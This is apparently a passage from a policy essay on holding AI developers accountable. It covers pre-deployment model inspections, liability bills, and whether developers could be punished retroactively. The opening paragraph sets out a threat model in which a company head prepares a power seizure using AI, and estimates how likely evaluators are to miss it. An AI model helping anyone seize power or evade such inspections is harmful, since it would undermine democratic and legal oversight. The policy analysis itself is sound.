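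Inspections could do more than legal liability to restrain a company head who plans to seize power. Evaluators would test models before the company used them internally, when its head could still be arrested. Suppose the takeover takes two years to prepare and evaluators have a 10% chance of noticing in each quarter. The chance that they miss it in all eight quarters is 43%, but it falls to 10% if their chance of noticing rises to 25% per quarter. A government planning to seize power together with the company could tell its own evaluators to ignore warning signs, though independent inspectors might be harder to silence.

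Hashim and colleagues see timing as the main problem with the SAFE AI Act. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most other measures would start only after 18 months. In the meantime, a White House task force has told leading developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026. A future president could withdraw that demand more easily than Congress could repeal a law.

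Other proposals focus on lawsuits. The draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes a Senate draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies but override state AI laws. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, has written a model bill for strict liability. It would allow class actions, ban forced arbitration, give victims six years to sue after discovering an injury, and stop developers from using contracts to make others pay their damages. These proposals would not remove the judgment-proof problem, but they would make a company more likely to pay for harms it can afford.

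### Punishment for acts that were legal at the time

Even if the law is weak today, a future government might punish AI developers for what they are doing now. In *Holly's basilisk*, Elmore argues that a disaster large enough to make the world stop AI development would also turn people against those responsible. Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, compares the trials that might follow with Nuremberg, where the defence objected that there can be no crime without a law. In Elmore's view, AI developers worry about being left out of a future run by superintelligence but forget what might happen to them if the world decided to stop AI development.

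The principle against retroactive punishment is stronger than the comparison with Nuremberg suggests. The American constitution forbids Congress and the states to punish an act that was legal when it was committed, and the Rome Statute has a similar rule. The judges at Nuremberg treated the principle as a matter of justice and argued that the defendants must have known they were doing wrong. States had already renounced aggressive war by treaty, and murder was a crime everywhere. Building a powerful AI system openly, with the government's knowledge, would be much harder to present as an obvious crime.

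Human rights treaties allow trials for acts that were already criminal under international law or generally recognised principles. In 1997 a German court convicted Egon Krenz, East Germany's last communist leader, over the shooting of people who tried to cross the Berlin Wall. The European Court of Human Rights upheld the conviction, ruling that the killings had broken both East Germany's own laws and international law, whatever its officials did in practice. Prosecutors could similarly use existing manslaughter or fraud laws against a developer who knowingly took a deadly risk or lied about it.

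Retroactive civil liability is easier to impose. A 1980 American law made companies pay to clean up toxic waste they had dumped legally years earlier, and courts upheld the law. Congress could pass a similar law after an AI disaster, but the companies could pay no more than their remaining assets were worth.

Such a distant threat probably changes little today. Developers cannot easily avoid acts that a future court would punish, because they cannot know which acts those are. Each may also think that stopping alone would only let a competitor take the same risk. Fear of a later trial could also make developers hide near misses. LawAI suggests that European regulators should treat companies that report all their incidents more leniently, much as aviation authorities protect people who report safety problems.

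A company head who tried to take over a state would have no such defence. Conspiring to overthrow the government by force is already a crime in the United States, as are breaking into computers and defrauding investors. Prosecutors could bring charges under existing law, but they would have to discover the plan while they could still make an arrest.
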